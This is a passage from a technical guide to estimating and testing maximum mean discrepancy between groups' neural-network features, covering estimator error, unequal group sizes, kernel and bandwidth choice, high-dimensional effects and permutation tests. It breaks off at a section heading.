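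If the groups are identical, μ_P − μ_Q is zero and the first two terms vanish. When both groups have n members, the standard deviation, which is the typical size of the error, then falls in proportion to 1/n. If the groups differ, the first two terms usually dominate and the standard deviation falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. The table applies the formula to the normal distributions from the previous section, with σ = 1. The true MMD² is 0 in the middle column and 0.177 in the last.

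| Members in each sample | Standard deviation, both groups N(0, 1) | Standard deviation, N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 0.0077 | 0.053 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.00077 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 and 10,000 | 0.000077 | 0.0053 |
| 100 and 1,000 | 0.0042 | 0.039 |
| 100 and 10,000 | 0.0039 | 0.038 |

All these results assume members are independent draws from their group. Ten scans of the same patient carry less information than scans of ten patients, so an analyst who counts them as ten members will understate the error.

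A better estimator could reduce the error by at most a constant factor. Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó prove in *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (2026) that every estimator of the MMD from samples of m and n members has a worst-case error of at least order 1/√m + 1/√n. They start from one distribution and a bounded function φ whose average over it is zero, then build two groups by multiplying the probabilities by 1 + c₁φ/√m in one and by 1 − c₂φ/√n in the other, where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The MMD between these groups is of order 1/√m + 1/√n, but no method can reliably distinguish samples of these sizes from samples of two identical groups. Any estimator must therefore be wrong by about that much in at least one of the two cases. Earlier proofs covered the Gaussian kernel on ordinary feature vectors, and this one extends the limit to unbounded kernels and much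 more general kinds of data.

### Accuracy and detection

An estimate can be too imprecise to measure a difference well but still show clearly that one exists. With 1,000 members per group, the estimate for the shifted pair in the table is typically off by 0.017, or about 10% of the true value of 0.177. But estimates for identical groups typically differ from zero by only 0.00077, and the true value for the shifted pair is 230 times as large. To detect a difference, the analyst compares the estimate with this smaller spread, as in a significance test.

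The reverse happens when the distance is tiny. In the previous section, a rapid ripple moved about one seventh of a group's probability and produced an MMD² of about 0.0000004. Each group would need about 1.7 million members just to bring the noise down to the size of that distance. Gretton and colleagues show that the smallest MMD their test can detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(m + n), so the smallest detectable MMD² shrinks in proportion to 1/(m + n).

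This also makes an error rate that does not depend on dimension less reassuring. If we add nine features with the same N(0, 1) distribution in both groups to the shifted pair and keep σ at 1, MMD² falls from 0.177 to 0.0013, because the extra features make all members dissimilar. With 100 members per group, the spread of the estimate for identical groups also falls, from 0.0077 to 0.00047. The estimate is more accurate in absolute terms, but the distance has dropped from 23 times the spread to less than 3 times. A larger bandwidth would recover part of the loss.

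No method can guarantee detecting a difference between two distributions at a fixed sample size without assumptions about that difference. Gretton and colleagues show this by drawing m² values from P and defining Q as the uniform distribution over those values. The two distributions can be very different, since P can be continuous while Q has finitely many values. But a sample of m values from Q has a more than 60% chance of containing no repeats, in which case it is indistinguishable from a sample from P.

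### Groups of unequal size

Fairness data usually contain far fewer members of some groups than of others. Both estimators work with unequal sample sizes, but much of the theory for the unbiased one, including the standard method for choosing a kernel, assumed m = n. Analysts who relied on that theory cut the larger group down to the size of the smaller.

The last two rows of the table show how much precision is lost by discarding members of the larger group. For identical groups, comparing 100 members with 10,000 gives a standard deviation of 0.0039, and discarding 9,900 members of the larger group nearly doubles it to 0.0077. The precision depends roughly on the harmonic mean of the group sizes, 2/(1/m + 1/n), so comparing 100 members with 10,000 is about as precise as comparing 198 with 198. Increasing the larger group from 1,000 to 10,000 hardly helps, so beyond that point the analyst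 needs more members of the smaller group.

Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, supplied the missing theory by deriving the unbiased estimator's distribution for large samples, even when one group grows much faster than the other. They treated the estimator as a generalized U-statistic. A U-statistic averages a function over all sets of distinct sample members, and a generalized U-statistic draws those members from several samples of different sizes. The estimator's fluctuations scale with the size of the smaller group. They state that unlimited extra data from the larger group would reduce the variance by a factor of two. For identical groups, however, their limit theorem implies a factor of two in the standard deviation, and therefore four in the variance.

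They tested the practical gain on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs, and CIFAR-10.1, a later set of 2,031 images meant to match it. They trained a kernel on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10.1 and between 1,000 and 8,000 from CIFAR-10, then used other images to test whether the two sets differ. One procedure used equal numbers from both sets in each training step and in the test, while the other kept the unequal ratio throughout. The table gives the power (the share of tests that detected the difference), averaged over ten rounds of training.

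| CIFAR-10 images per CIFAR-10.1 image | Equal samples | Unequal samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.999 |

The first row is a tie, given standard errors of 0.07 to 0.08. In the other rows, both procedures had the same training images, so the advantage comes from how they used the data. The experiment does not separate the effect of the larger test samples from that of the better training criterion.

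Wei and colleagues also published an exact variance formula, but its terms that involve both groups contain an error, which the formula above corrects. Zhong and colleagues estimate each term of the corrected formula from sums over distinct members, so the variance estimate is also unbiased at any sample size. Like the unbiased estimate of MMD², it can be negative, as it was for two samples of 1,000 from the same Laplace distribution. When the groups are identical, only the last three terms matter, and their sum was positive in all of Zhong and colleagues' comparisons of such groups.

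When the groups clearly differ, the exact estimator gives nearly the same result as the simpler, slightly biased one by Wei and colleagues. Its result was within 1% of theirs for two Laplace distributions one unit apart, with 316 members in one sample and four fifths as many in the other. An analyst can use either estimator to report an error margin beside the distance.

### Computing cost

For N = m + n vectors of d features, computing the kernel matrix takes on the order of N²d operations. Groups of 10,000 members give about 200 million distinct pairs, which a graphics processor handles in seconds. Groups of a million give 10,000 times as many. Memory is easier to save, since a program can compute the matrix in pieces and keep only the running sums.

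The cheapest alternative uses each vector once. For two members of each group, the quantity

h = k(x₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(x₂, y₁)

is an unbiased estimate of MMD² on its own. Gretton and colleagues average h over separate sets of four vectors, in time proportional to N. The program needs to hold only four vectors at once, so it can process a continuous stream of data. The price is noise. For the normal distributions above, with 1,000 members per group, the standard deviation for the shifted pair rises from 0.017 to 0.028. For identical groups it rises from 0.00077 to 0.024, so the method loses far more in detecting small differences than in measuring large ones.

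Zaremba, Gretton and Blaschko (2013), in *B-tests*, proposed a compromise that splits both samples into blocks of b members per group, computes the unbiased estimate within each block and averages the results. With n members per group, the time is proportional to nb, and for identical groups the variance is proportional to 1/(nb). They suggested b = √n, which makes the time proportional to n^1.5. They tested the method on two distributions in the plane, each a grid of 25 clusters, round in one and elongated in the other. The table shows how many members per group they needed to bring the rates of false alarms and missed differences down to 5% each.

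| Block size b | Members needed per group | Members × block size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26,400 | 53,000 |
| 8 | 3,850 | 31,000 |
| √n | 886 | 26,000 |
| All members | about 186 | 35,000 |

The last column is roughly proportional to the number of kernel values computed, and it varies only by a factor of two. To reach the same reliability, small blocks need about as much kernel computation as the full matrix and up to 140 times as much data. However, they make a significance threshold easy to compute, because the average over many blocks is close to normally distributed. They make sense for domain comparisons with millions of unlabelled images. For a demographic group with 200 members, the full estimator takes almost no computation and makes full use of the data.

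Random Fourier features keep all the data and approximate the kernel instead. According to *Minimax Optimal Kernel Two-Sample Tests with Random Features* (2025), Zhao and Meng first used them for the MMD in 2015. If k(x, x) = 1, the kernel's frequency weights Λ from Bochner's theorem form a probability distribution. For a Gaussian kernel this is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/σ in each coordinate. Draw R frequencies ω₁, …, ω_R from it and map each vector x to the 2R numbers

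ψ(x) = (1/√R) · (cos⟨ω₁, x⟩, sin⟨ω₁, x⟩, …, cos⟨ω_R, x⟩, sin⟨ω_R, x⟩).

The inner product of ψ(x) and ψ(y) is the average of cos⟨ω_r, x − y⟩ over the R frequencies, and its expected value is k(x, y). Using this inner product in place of k, the biased estimate of MMD² becomes the ordinary squared distance between the two groups' average ψ vectors. Computing it takes time proportional to NRd, which is faster than evaluating k on every pair of samples whenever R is much smaller than N.

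For a Gaussian kernel, the approximate kernel value computed from R frequencies has a standard deviation of (1 − k(x, y)²)/√(2R). This is at most 0.022 with 1,000 frequencies, and reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many. Every pair shares the same frequencies, so adding members to the groups does not average this error away. Zhong and colleagues compared the approximation with exact values for two Laplace distributions, using samples of 10,000 and 12,000. The exact estimate was 0.1144, and the approximations with 64 to 1,024 frequencies ranged from 0.1098 to 0.1178, without improving steadily as the number of frequencies grew. The largest errors, 3% to 4%, are about the same size as the sampling error.

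Too few frequencies can also make the test miss a difference. Choi and Kim (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features*, prove that for any fixed R there are infinitely many pairs of different distributions that the test detects hardly more often than it raises false alarms, however large the samples. Such distributions agree, or nearly agree, at the frequencies drawn. If R grows with the sample size, however slowly, the test eventually detects every fixed difference. Choi and Kim also show that, for sufficiently smooth distributions, the test with a suitable R matches the detection rate of the full kernel matrix in less than quadratic time.

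## Choosing the layer, the scaling and the kernel

The estimators above need one vector per input and a kernel. An analyst therefore has to choose a layer, decide how to summarize its activations in one vector and whether to rescale the features, and pick a kernel and a bandwidth. Each choice changes the result, sometimes by a factor of thousands.

### Layer and pooling

If κ is a kernel on the outputs of any function z, then κ(z(a), z(b)) is a kernel on the inputs a and b (Sutherland, Tung and colleagues, 2016, *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*). Here z is the network up to the chosen layer, so choosing a layer is part of choosing a kernel on the images or texts. If the network maps two different images to the same vector at that layer, no kernel on the layer's outputs can distinguish them.

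A layer computed entirely from the one before it can lose a difference between groups but cannot create one, so if men's and women's scans have the same feature distribution at one layer, they have the same distribution at every later layer. The MMD can still rise from layer to layer, because a layer may stretch the directions in which the groups differ. A rising MMD therefore doesn't show that later layers contain more information about the group.

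To find out whether a predictor receives different inputs from two groups, the analyst should use the vector the predictor receives, usually the last layer before the output. For example, in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) took features of men's and women's online biographies from the final layer of BERT, a pretrained language model. They removed the gender difference and trained classifiers on the result to predict occupation.

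When there is no predictor to examine, analysts often borrow a network trained for another task. Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging*, compared brain scans from an Alzheimer's study using a network trained to predict age from other people's scans. They did not train it further on the scans they compared, which is sensible because a network can represent its training images differently from new ones. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, warn that borrowed features help only if they suit the difference in question, which is hard to know in advance. For example, a network trained to predict age may discard a difference unrelated to age.

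Most layers produce many vectors per input, one for each token (a word or part of a word) in a language model and one for each grid position in an image network. Pooling reduces these to a single vector. Saillenfest and Lemberger used the vector of a special marker that BERT places at the start of every text. In models that read from left to right, the last token's vector is the usual choice because only it can depend on the whole text. The most common alternative is to average over all tokens or positions.

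Averaging discards how the vectors vary within an input. If a feature is 1 on half the tokens of a text and −1 on the other half, its average is zero, as it is for a text where the feature is zero throughout. The spread of the averages also depends on text length. With independent tokens of variance 1, the standard deviation of the average is 0.2 over 25 tokens and 0.1 over 100. Two groups that differ only in how much they write will then differ in their averaged features. Keeping every position preserves the variation within an input, but it turns a 7 × 7 grid of 2,048 features into a vector of 100,352 numbers.

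### Scaling the features

A Gaussian kernel depends on distances, so features with larger numerical ranges affect it more. Standardizing subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives all features equal weight. The analyst should compute both from the combined groups or from a separate reference set, because standardizing each group by its own mean and standard deviation would turn N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) into identical distributions. Equal weighting also increases the influence of features that barely vary, which may be mostly noise.

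Dividing each vector by its length keeps only its direction. This suits a predictor that uses only directions. With other predictors, it may remove a real difference, since two groups whose vectors differ only in length become identical.

Principal component analysis reduces the number of features by keeping the directions in which the data vary most, but the groups may differ in other directions. For example, if one direction has variance 100 and no group difference, and another has variance 1 and a shift between groups, keeping only the first component removes the whole difference.

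### The kernel family

The linear kernel is the simplest choice. It compares only the group means, needs no bandwidth and is easy to explain. It makes sense when a linear predictor will use the features. Javanbakhat and colleagues used it on 2,048 features, with the statistic mn/(m + n) times the squared distance between the two mean vectors.

The Gaussian kernel is the usual choice for detecting differences of any kind. The Laplacian kernel gives more weight to fine detail. For a single feature and a bandwidth of 1, its weight at frequency 6 is about 2.7% of its weight at frequency 0, while the Gaussian's percentage is far smaller. The energy distance, described earlier, has no bandwidth to choose. For the other kernels, the bandwidth may matter more than the kernel family, according to *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa, 2017).

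### What the bandwidth does

The table gives MMD² under a Gaussian kernel for two pairs of normal distributions, and the ratio of each value to the noise. The noise is the standard deviation of the unbiased estimate of MMD² for two samples of 100 from N(0, 1).

| σ | MMD², N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) | Ratio to noise | MMD², N(0, 1) and N(0, 4) | Ratio to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 5 | 0.017 | 3 |
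| 1 | 0.177 | 23 | 0.094 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.0097 | 35 | 0.0006 | 2 |

MMD² is small at both extremes, for different reasons. When σ is tiny, only vectors that almost coincide have any similarity. For a single feature with densities p and q,

MMD² ≈ σ√(2π) · ∫ (p(x) − q(x))² dx,

which goes to zero with σ. In a finite sample, the kernel matrix becomes the identity matrix. The unbiased estimate is then 0, whatever the data.

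When σ is very large, every similarity is close to 1, and the kernel is approximately 1 − ‖x − y‖²/(2σ²). In the formula for MMD² the ones cancel, which leaves

MMD² ≈ (2E‖X − Y‖² − E‖X − X′‖² − E‖Y − Y′‖²)/(2σ²) = ‖m_P − m_Q‖²/σ².

*Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport* (2026) proves this limit for a single feature with a finite fourth moment. A very wide Gaussian kernel thus behaves like a linear kernel divided by σ². The value and its noise shrink equally fast, so a shift in means remains easy to detect. In the table, it is easier to detect at σ = 10 than at σ = 1. The contribution from a difference in variance shrinks in proportion to 1/σ⁴ and becomes too small to distinguish from the noise.

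### The median heuristic

Since the kernel depends on distance relative to σ, it's natural to set σ near the typical distance between points. The median heuristic pools the two samples and sets σ from the median distance between all pairs of points. If H is the median squared distance, Garreau and colleagues set σ² = H/2 and note that other authors use σ² = H. Some papers also leave out the 2 in the Gaussian formula. Two points at the median distance can therefore have a similarity of 0.61, 0.37 or 0.14, depending on the version of the heuristic. Saillenfest and Lemberger used the mean squared distance instead of the median.

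When the groups differ in size, the larger one mostly determines the bandwidth. If an analyst compares 100 members with 10,000, about 98% of the pairs lie within the larger group.

The median heuristic often works well. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) compares six bandwidths in simulations and finds that the median performs about as well as the best fixed value, while the extremes of 0.1 and 10 clearly lose power. Garreau and colleagues found that the heuristic nearly matched the bandwidth chosen to maximize power for normal distributions with different means, if the shift between them was large. The heuristic chose too large a bandwidth for normal distributions with different variances.

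The median bandwidth fails when the groups differ on a much finer scale than the typical distance between points. Suppose a feature has ten equally common clusters, 20 units apart, in both groups. Within each cluster, the standard deviation is 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. The median distance is about 60, because most pairs come from different clusters. With σ = 60, MMD² is about 0.00000003, and with σ = 1 it is 0.0094. With 10,000 members per group, the noise is about 0.00009 at σ = 60 and 0.00006 at σ = 1. The difference is therefore undetectable with the median bandwidth, although it is easy to detect with σ = 1.

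Gretton, Sriperumbudur and colleagues demonstrated this failure in *Optimal kernel choice for large-scale two-sample tests* (2012), using grids of round and elongated clusters like those in the earlier block-size experiment. With 10,000 points per group and a 5% false alarm rate, a test using the median heuristic missed the difference 95% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Features from a classifier may well have this structure, since classes often form well-separated clusters and demographic groups may differ only within them.

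### Several bandwidths at once

A simple remedy is to add Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths. The sum is also a kernel, and its MMD² is the sum of the separate values. Saillenfest and Lemberger used five bandwidths, from one eighth of their typical distance to twice that distance. In their application, this gave only a modest gain over a single bandwidth, and using more than two made little difference.

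A sum of kernels helps only if it includes one at the right scale. In the ten-cluster example, a bandwidth of one eighth of the median distance is 7.5, which gives an MMD² of about 0.0002, only a little over twice the noise. Gretton and colleagues searched a wider range of bandwidths, from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2¹⁵, and chose the kernel with the largest ratio of estimated MMD² to its standard deviation. On the grids, choosing a single bandwidth this way worked as well as finding the best weighted sum.

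The rational quadratic kernel combines infinitely many bandwidths in one formula:

k(x, y) = (1 + ‖x − y‖²/(2αℓ²))^(−α).

The rational quadratic kernel is the average of Gaussian kernels whose values of 1/σ² follow a gamma distribution with shape α and mean 1/ℓ². The length ℓ sets the typical scale, and a smaller α spreads the weight over a wider range of bandwidths. With α = 1, two points at a distance of 10ℓ have a similarity of 0.02, while a Gaussian kernel with σ = ℓ gives 2 × 10⁻²². The analyst still has to choose ℓ, but a poor choice matters less than it would with a Gaussian kernel.

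### Kernels computed on a trained network

All the kernels above except the linear one treat distances in the same way everywhere in the feature space. If one region is much denser than another, or the clusters have different shapes, no single bandwidth suits all of them. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a network to produce the kernel:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε)·κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε]·q(x, y).

Here φ is the trained network, κ is a Gaussian kernel on its outputs, q is a Gaussian kernel on the original vectors, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. The factor q prevents the network from treating very distant inputs as similar. Together with ε, it also ensures that the kernel is characteristic, even if training goes badly.

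Training adjusts φ, ε and both bandwidths to maximize

J = MMD²/s,

where s/√n is the standard deviation of the estimate in large samples of n members per group when the groups differ. In large samples, the kernel with the highest J gives nearly the most powerful test. Maximizing MMD² alone would not work, because multiplying a kernel by 100 multiplies MMD² by 100 without making the test any better. In practice the algorithm estimates J on small batches, adding a tiny constant to the variance so that the ratio stays stable, and follows its gradient. The analyst must then test on data not used in training.

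Liu and colleagues compared this kernel with a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth they trained with the same criterion, and with a test based on a classifier's accuracy. The table gives the power of each test.

| Test | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, 1,031 images each | Real and generated digits, 400 each | Particle collisions with and without Higgs bosons, 3,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
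| Classifier accuracy | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Deep kernel | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The gain was large for images and negligible for the particle data, which had only four features. Across four datasets, the deep kernel's average power was 0.76 when it was trained to maximize J, 0.65 when it was trained to maximize MMD², and 0.60 when its network was trained as an ordinary classifier.

A deep kernel is a good choice for deciding whether two groups differ, but it is less suitable for measuring how far apart they are, because training tailors it to one pair of groups. If an analyst trains one kernel to compare men with women and another to compare two age groups, the two distances are on different scales.

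### Many features

For two groups with d independent features of variance 1, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, derive a formula equivalent to

MMD² = 2·(σ²/(σ² + 2))^(d/2)·(1 − exp(−‖m_P − m_Q‖²/(2(σ² + 2)))),

where the groups are normal and differ only in their means. The average squared distance between two members of the same group is 2d, so the typical distance grows in proportion to √d. In the simulations of *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020), the median distance was about 10 with 100 features and 14 with 200. Distances also become more alike. The standard deviation of the squared distance is √(2/d) times its average, or about 6% with 512 features, so nearly all pairs are about equally similar.

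Suppose the two groups differ by 1 in the mean of one feature and have the same distribution in the others. In the table, σ is the typical distance √(2d), and each group has 100 members.

| Features | σ | MMD² | Noise for identical groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.17 | 0.0060 | 28 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.028 | 0.0026 | 11 |
| 100 | 14 | 0.0030 | 0.00086 | 3.5 |
| 512 | 32 | 0.00059 | 0.00038 | 1.6 |

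As in the earlier example with ten features, the distance falls faster than the estimate's error, even though σ now grows with the number of features. Reddi and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where power declined with dimension at every bandwidth they tried. If the bandwidth grows more slowly than √d, MMD² shrinks exponentially. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) shows that, for shifts in means, power no longer depends on the bandwidth once the bandwidth is at least of order √d.

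How much this matters depends on how the group difference grows with dimension. Reddi and colleagues fix the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are, as dimension grows, and regard this as the fair comparison. Some earlier experiments that seemed to show little loss of power instead shifted every feature by 1, which makes the problem easier with each added feature. A demographic attribute may affect hundreds of a network's features slightly, so real cases may fall between these two settings.

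When nearly all distances are equal, a Gaussian kernel is close to a straight line over the range of distances that occur. It then responds mainly to means and overall spread, even though it is characteristic. Similarly, *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) reports that a standard distance-based test of independence has practically no power in high dimensions when two vectors are related nonlinearly but their components are uncorrelated.

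### A few very large features

In many transformers, a few features take values far larger than the rest. The median heuristic makes σ² roughly twice the sum of all the features' variances, as *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) shows, so these few features can determine the bandwidth and most of the distances.

Suppose a representation has 768 independent normal features, three with a standard deviation of 50 and the rest with a standard deviation of 1. The three account for 91% of the total variance. Two groups of 1,000 members each differ by 0.1 in the mean of each of the other 765 features. With σ² set to twice the total variance, MMD² is 0.0003 and the noise is 0.0004, so the difference is undetectable. After the features are standardized, MMD² is 0.0030 and the noise is 0.00003, so MMD² is about 97 times the noise.

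Conversely, if the groups differ only in one of the large features, the raw MMD may be high even though the other 767 features are the same. Many transformers rescale a layer's vector before the next computation uses it, so features taken after that step better reflect what the later layers receive. An analyst who finds very large features should report the distance with and without standardizing.

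### Comparing layers and models

In many networks, multiplying a layer's features by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. With σ fixed at 1, this rescaling would lower the MMD² between N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) from 0.177 to 0.031. Setting σ from the median distance removes the effect of feature scale, but not the effect of the number of features. In the table above, the same shift gives an MMD² of 0.17 with one feature and 0.00059 with 512. So a raw MMD² of 0.01 at one layer and 0.002 at another does not show that the groups differ more at the first layer.

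Several standardized versions are more useful:

- **Ratio to noise.** Divide the unbiased estimate by its standard deviation when the group labels are shuffled. This measures how clearly the groups differ, but it grows with sample size, so the comparison needs the same inputs at every layer.
- **The criterion J.** This also divides by a standard deviation but does not depend on sample size. For N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) with σ = 1, it is about 0.33 with either 100 or 10,000 members per group.
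- **Ratio to a reference difference.** Divide the distance between men and women by the distance between pneumonia and healthy scans, using the same layer and kernel. If the two distances are 0.002 and 0.01 at one layer, and 0.02 and 0.2 at another, the ratio falls from 0.2 to 0.1 although the raw distance between the sexes rises tenfold. The reference distance must be well above its noise.
- **Classifier accuracy.** Liu and colleagues show that a classifier's accuracy minus one half, with the groups weighted equally, is itself an MMD up to sign, for a kernel that equals ¼ when the classifier assigns both inputs to the first group and 0 otherwise. Its size always lies between 0 and ½, but it depends on how good the classifier is.

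None of these removes the dependence on the kernel, so the analyst should use the same rule for scaling and bandwidth throughout. When comparing stages of training, it is better to fix the kernel itself. *Adaptive generative moment matching networks for improved learning of dependence structures* (2025) evaluates every model with one fixed bandwidth, even though the method it studies changes its bandwidths during training.

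### What to report

To make an MMD reproducible, a report should state:

- the model version, the layer, and whether the features come before or after any normalization
- the pooling method
- any standardizing, length normalization or dimension reduction, and the data used to fit it
- the kernel's full formula, the numerical bandwidth, and the rule and data that produced it
- for a trained kernel, its architecture, training data and criterion
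- the estimator, and whether the value is MMD or MMD²
- the size of each group, how the members were sampled, and the estimate's standard deviation

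## Testing whether the groups' features differ

An estimate of MMD² can be positive even when two groups' features have the same distribution, so a positive value alone is not evidence that the groups differ. The biased estimate is positive for almost any two samples, and the unbiased one is often positive by chance. For two samples of 100 from N(0, 1), with a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, the unbiased estimate exceeds zero a little over a third of the time. To judge an observed value, the analyst needs the null distribution, which is the distribution of the estimate when the groups do not differ.

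### The null distribution

If the groups are identical, the gap between their two estimated mean embeddings is pure sampling error. In large samples, this error is roughly normal along each of a set of perpendicular directions in the RKHS. Its variance along direction l is λ_l(1/m + 1/n), where λ_l is the variance of the members' kernel functions in that direction. The squared distance adds up the squared errors, and the unbiased estimator in effect subtracts their average. Gretton and colleagues prove a limit equivalent to

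MMD²_u ≈ (1/m + 1/n) · Σ_l λ_l(z_l² − 1),

where the z_l are independent standard normal variables. Each z_l² has a chi-squared distribution with mean 1, so the estimate behaves like a weighted sum of centred chi-squared variables. The sum is skewed, with many small negative values and a few large positive ones.

The weights λ_l depend on the kernel and on the features' distribution. For features distributed as N(0, 1) and σ = 1, the four largest weights are about 0.24, 0.13, 0.03 and 0.02. With 100 members per group, 5% of the estimates then exceed about 0.015, which is twice their standard deviation of 0.0077.

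When the groups differ, the estimate is instead approximately normal around the true MMD². For N(0, 1) and N(1, 1), again with 100 members per group, its mean is 0.177 and its standard deviation is 0.053. The threshold of 0.015 is three standard deviations below that mean, so the test almost always detects the shift.

In practice the analyst doesn't know the weights and has to find the threshold another way. Gretton and colleagues derive one that holds for every distribution. For a kernel with values between 0 and 1, m members per group and a false alarm rate α, it is 4√(ln(1/α)/m). With 100 members per group and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.69, which is too high for the test to detect the shifted pair. They also fit a curve to the first four moments of the null distribution, which makes the test more sensitive. But such approximations often lack guarantees, as Chatterjee and Ramdas point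 out in *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025). Most analysts instead find the threshold by shuffling the group labels.

### The permutation test

1. Pool the feature vectors of both groups, compute the kernel matrix once, and estimate MMD² with the true labels.
2. Shuffle the labels at random, keeping the group sizes, and recompute the estimate from the same matrix.
3. Repeat until there are 999 shuffled values.
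4. Count the shuffled values at or above the observed one. If there are 4, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005.
5. Conclude that the groups differ if the p-value is at most a level chosen in advance, usually 0.05.

Suppose that both groups have the same distribution and all members are independent. The true labelling is then no different from a random one, so the observed value is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 values and lands in the top 50 at most 5% of the time. This argument holds for any number of members and doesn't require the weights λ_l. It also works for any other statistic, and *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) uses it for a family of distances.

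The 1 added to both counts stands for the observed labelling. Javanbakhat and colleagues leave it out and use the proportion of shuffled values above the observed one. That can give a p-value of zero, and with 200 shuffles it raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 5.5%.

Very small groups have too few distinct labellings for a permutation test to give a low p-value. With three members per group, there are only 20 labellings, and swapping the two groups leaves the estimate unchanged, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1.

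### What breaks the test

**Several images of one person.** *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) uses 130,486 retinal images from 31,805 patients, about four per patient. Images of the same patient resemble one another and all belong to the same group in the true labelling. Shuffling individual images scatters them across both groups, which makes the shuffled values too small. As an extreme case, suppose two groups of 100 patients are both drawn from N(0, 1), and each patient has four identical images. Shuffling images sets a threshold near 0.004, as if each group had 400 independent members, and the test then raises a false alarm about half the time. The analyst should shuffle patients, keeping each patient's images together. If every patient instead appears in both groups, for example because two cameras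 photographed everyone, the analyst should swap the labels within each patient.

If the analyst tries twenty kernel bandwidths on the test data and keeps the one with the largest estimate, the observed value tends to be larger than shuffled values computed with that same bandwidth, even when the groups don't differ. To avoid this, the analyst can tune on separate data or repeat the whole search after every shuffle. The median heuristic doesn't cause this problem when it uses the pooled sample, because shuffling labels doesn't change the pooled distances.

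**Many tests.** If the groups don't differ, twelve independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.0042 here. This is too strict when the tests are correlated, as tests on neighbouring layers are. A less strict method applies the same shuffles of the group labels to every layer, records the largest standardized distance across layers for each shuffle, and compares the observed maximum with these values. With 20 layers and 10 attributes, the Bonferroni level is 0.00025, which 999 shuffles can't reach because their smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

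The test can detect a difference between groups that comes from another variable, such as the camera used. Suppose a feature follows N(0, 1) on an old camera and N(1, 1) on a new one, for men and women alike. If 80% of the women's scans and 50% of the men's come from the new camera, the difference between the women's and men's mean embeddings is 0.3 times the difference between the cameras' embeddings. The squared distance between the cameras' embeddings is 0.177, so the squared distance between women and men is 0.3² · 0.177 ≈ 0.016. With 1,000 scans per group the threshold is about 0.0015, so the test easily detects a difference, even though only the camera causes it. Age and text length can have the same effect. Shuffling labels only among scans from the same camera corrects for the camera, because every shuffled group then has the same camera mix as the original, but it can't correct for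 differences that nobody recorded.

### Gaining power

Training a kernel on part of the data can make the test more sensitive, but it leaves fewer members for the test. When the two groups are identical, halving both doubles the noise.

Two methods from 2023 combine many fixed kernels without setting data aside. MMDAgg, by Antonin Schrab and colleagues, runs a test for each kernel and rejects if any estimate exceeds its adjusted threshold. It uses extra shuffles to adjust the thresholds so that the overall false alarm rate stays at 5%. MMD-FUSE, by Felix Biggs, Schrab and Arthur Gretton, merges the standardized estimates into one number close to their maximum and runs a single permutation test on it.

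More kernels do not always help. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *DUAL*, found that some random sets of five kernels had more power than all twenty together, since similar kernels mostly repeat the same information. Their method collects the kernels' estimates in a vector U and computes

T = n² · Uᵀ Σ⁻¹ U,

where Σ is the estimated covariance matrix of nU for identical groups. Dividing by Σ discounts kernels that move together. DUAL does split the data. It trains the kernels on one half to maximize T, and on the other half it keeps only those components of the standardized estimates whose signs match the training half. For the threshold, it pairs each member of one group with a member of the other and swaps random pairs, which is a restricted form of shuffling.

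The table gives the power on grids of clusters like those in the earlier bandwidth examples. DUAL trained on N pairs and tested on another N, while the other methods used all 2N for testing.

| N | DUAL | MMDAgg | MMD-FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 300 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 0.998 |

Training made little difference when there was very little data or plenty of it. It helped more when the starting bandwidths were random rather than taken from the data, in which case the powers at N = 200 were 0.59, 0.41 and 0.44. Training also takes time. On photographs with N = 900, DUAL took 22 seconds to train and 1.5 seconds to test, while each of the other methods took about 1.6 seconds in total.

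### Tests without shuffling, and other distances

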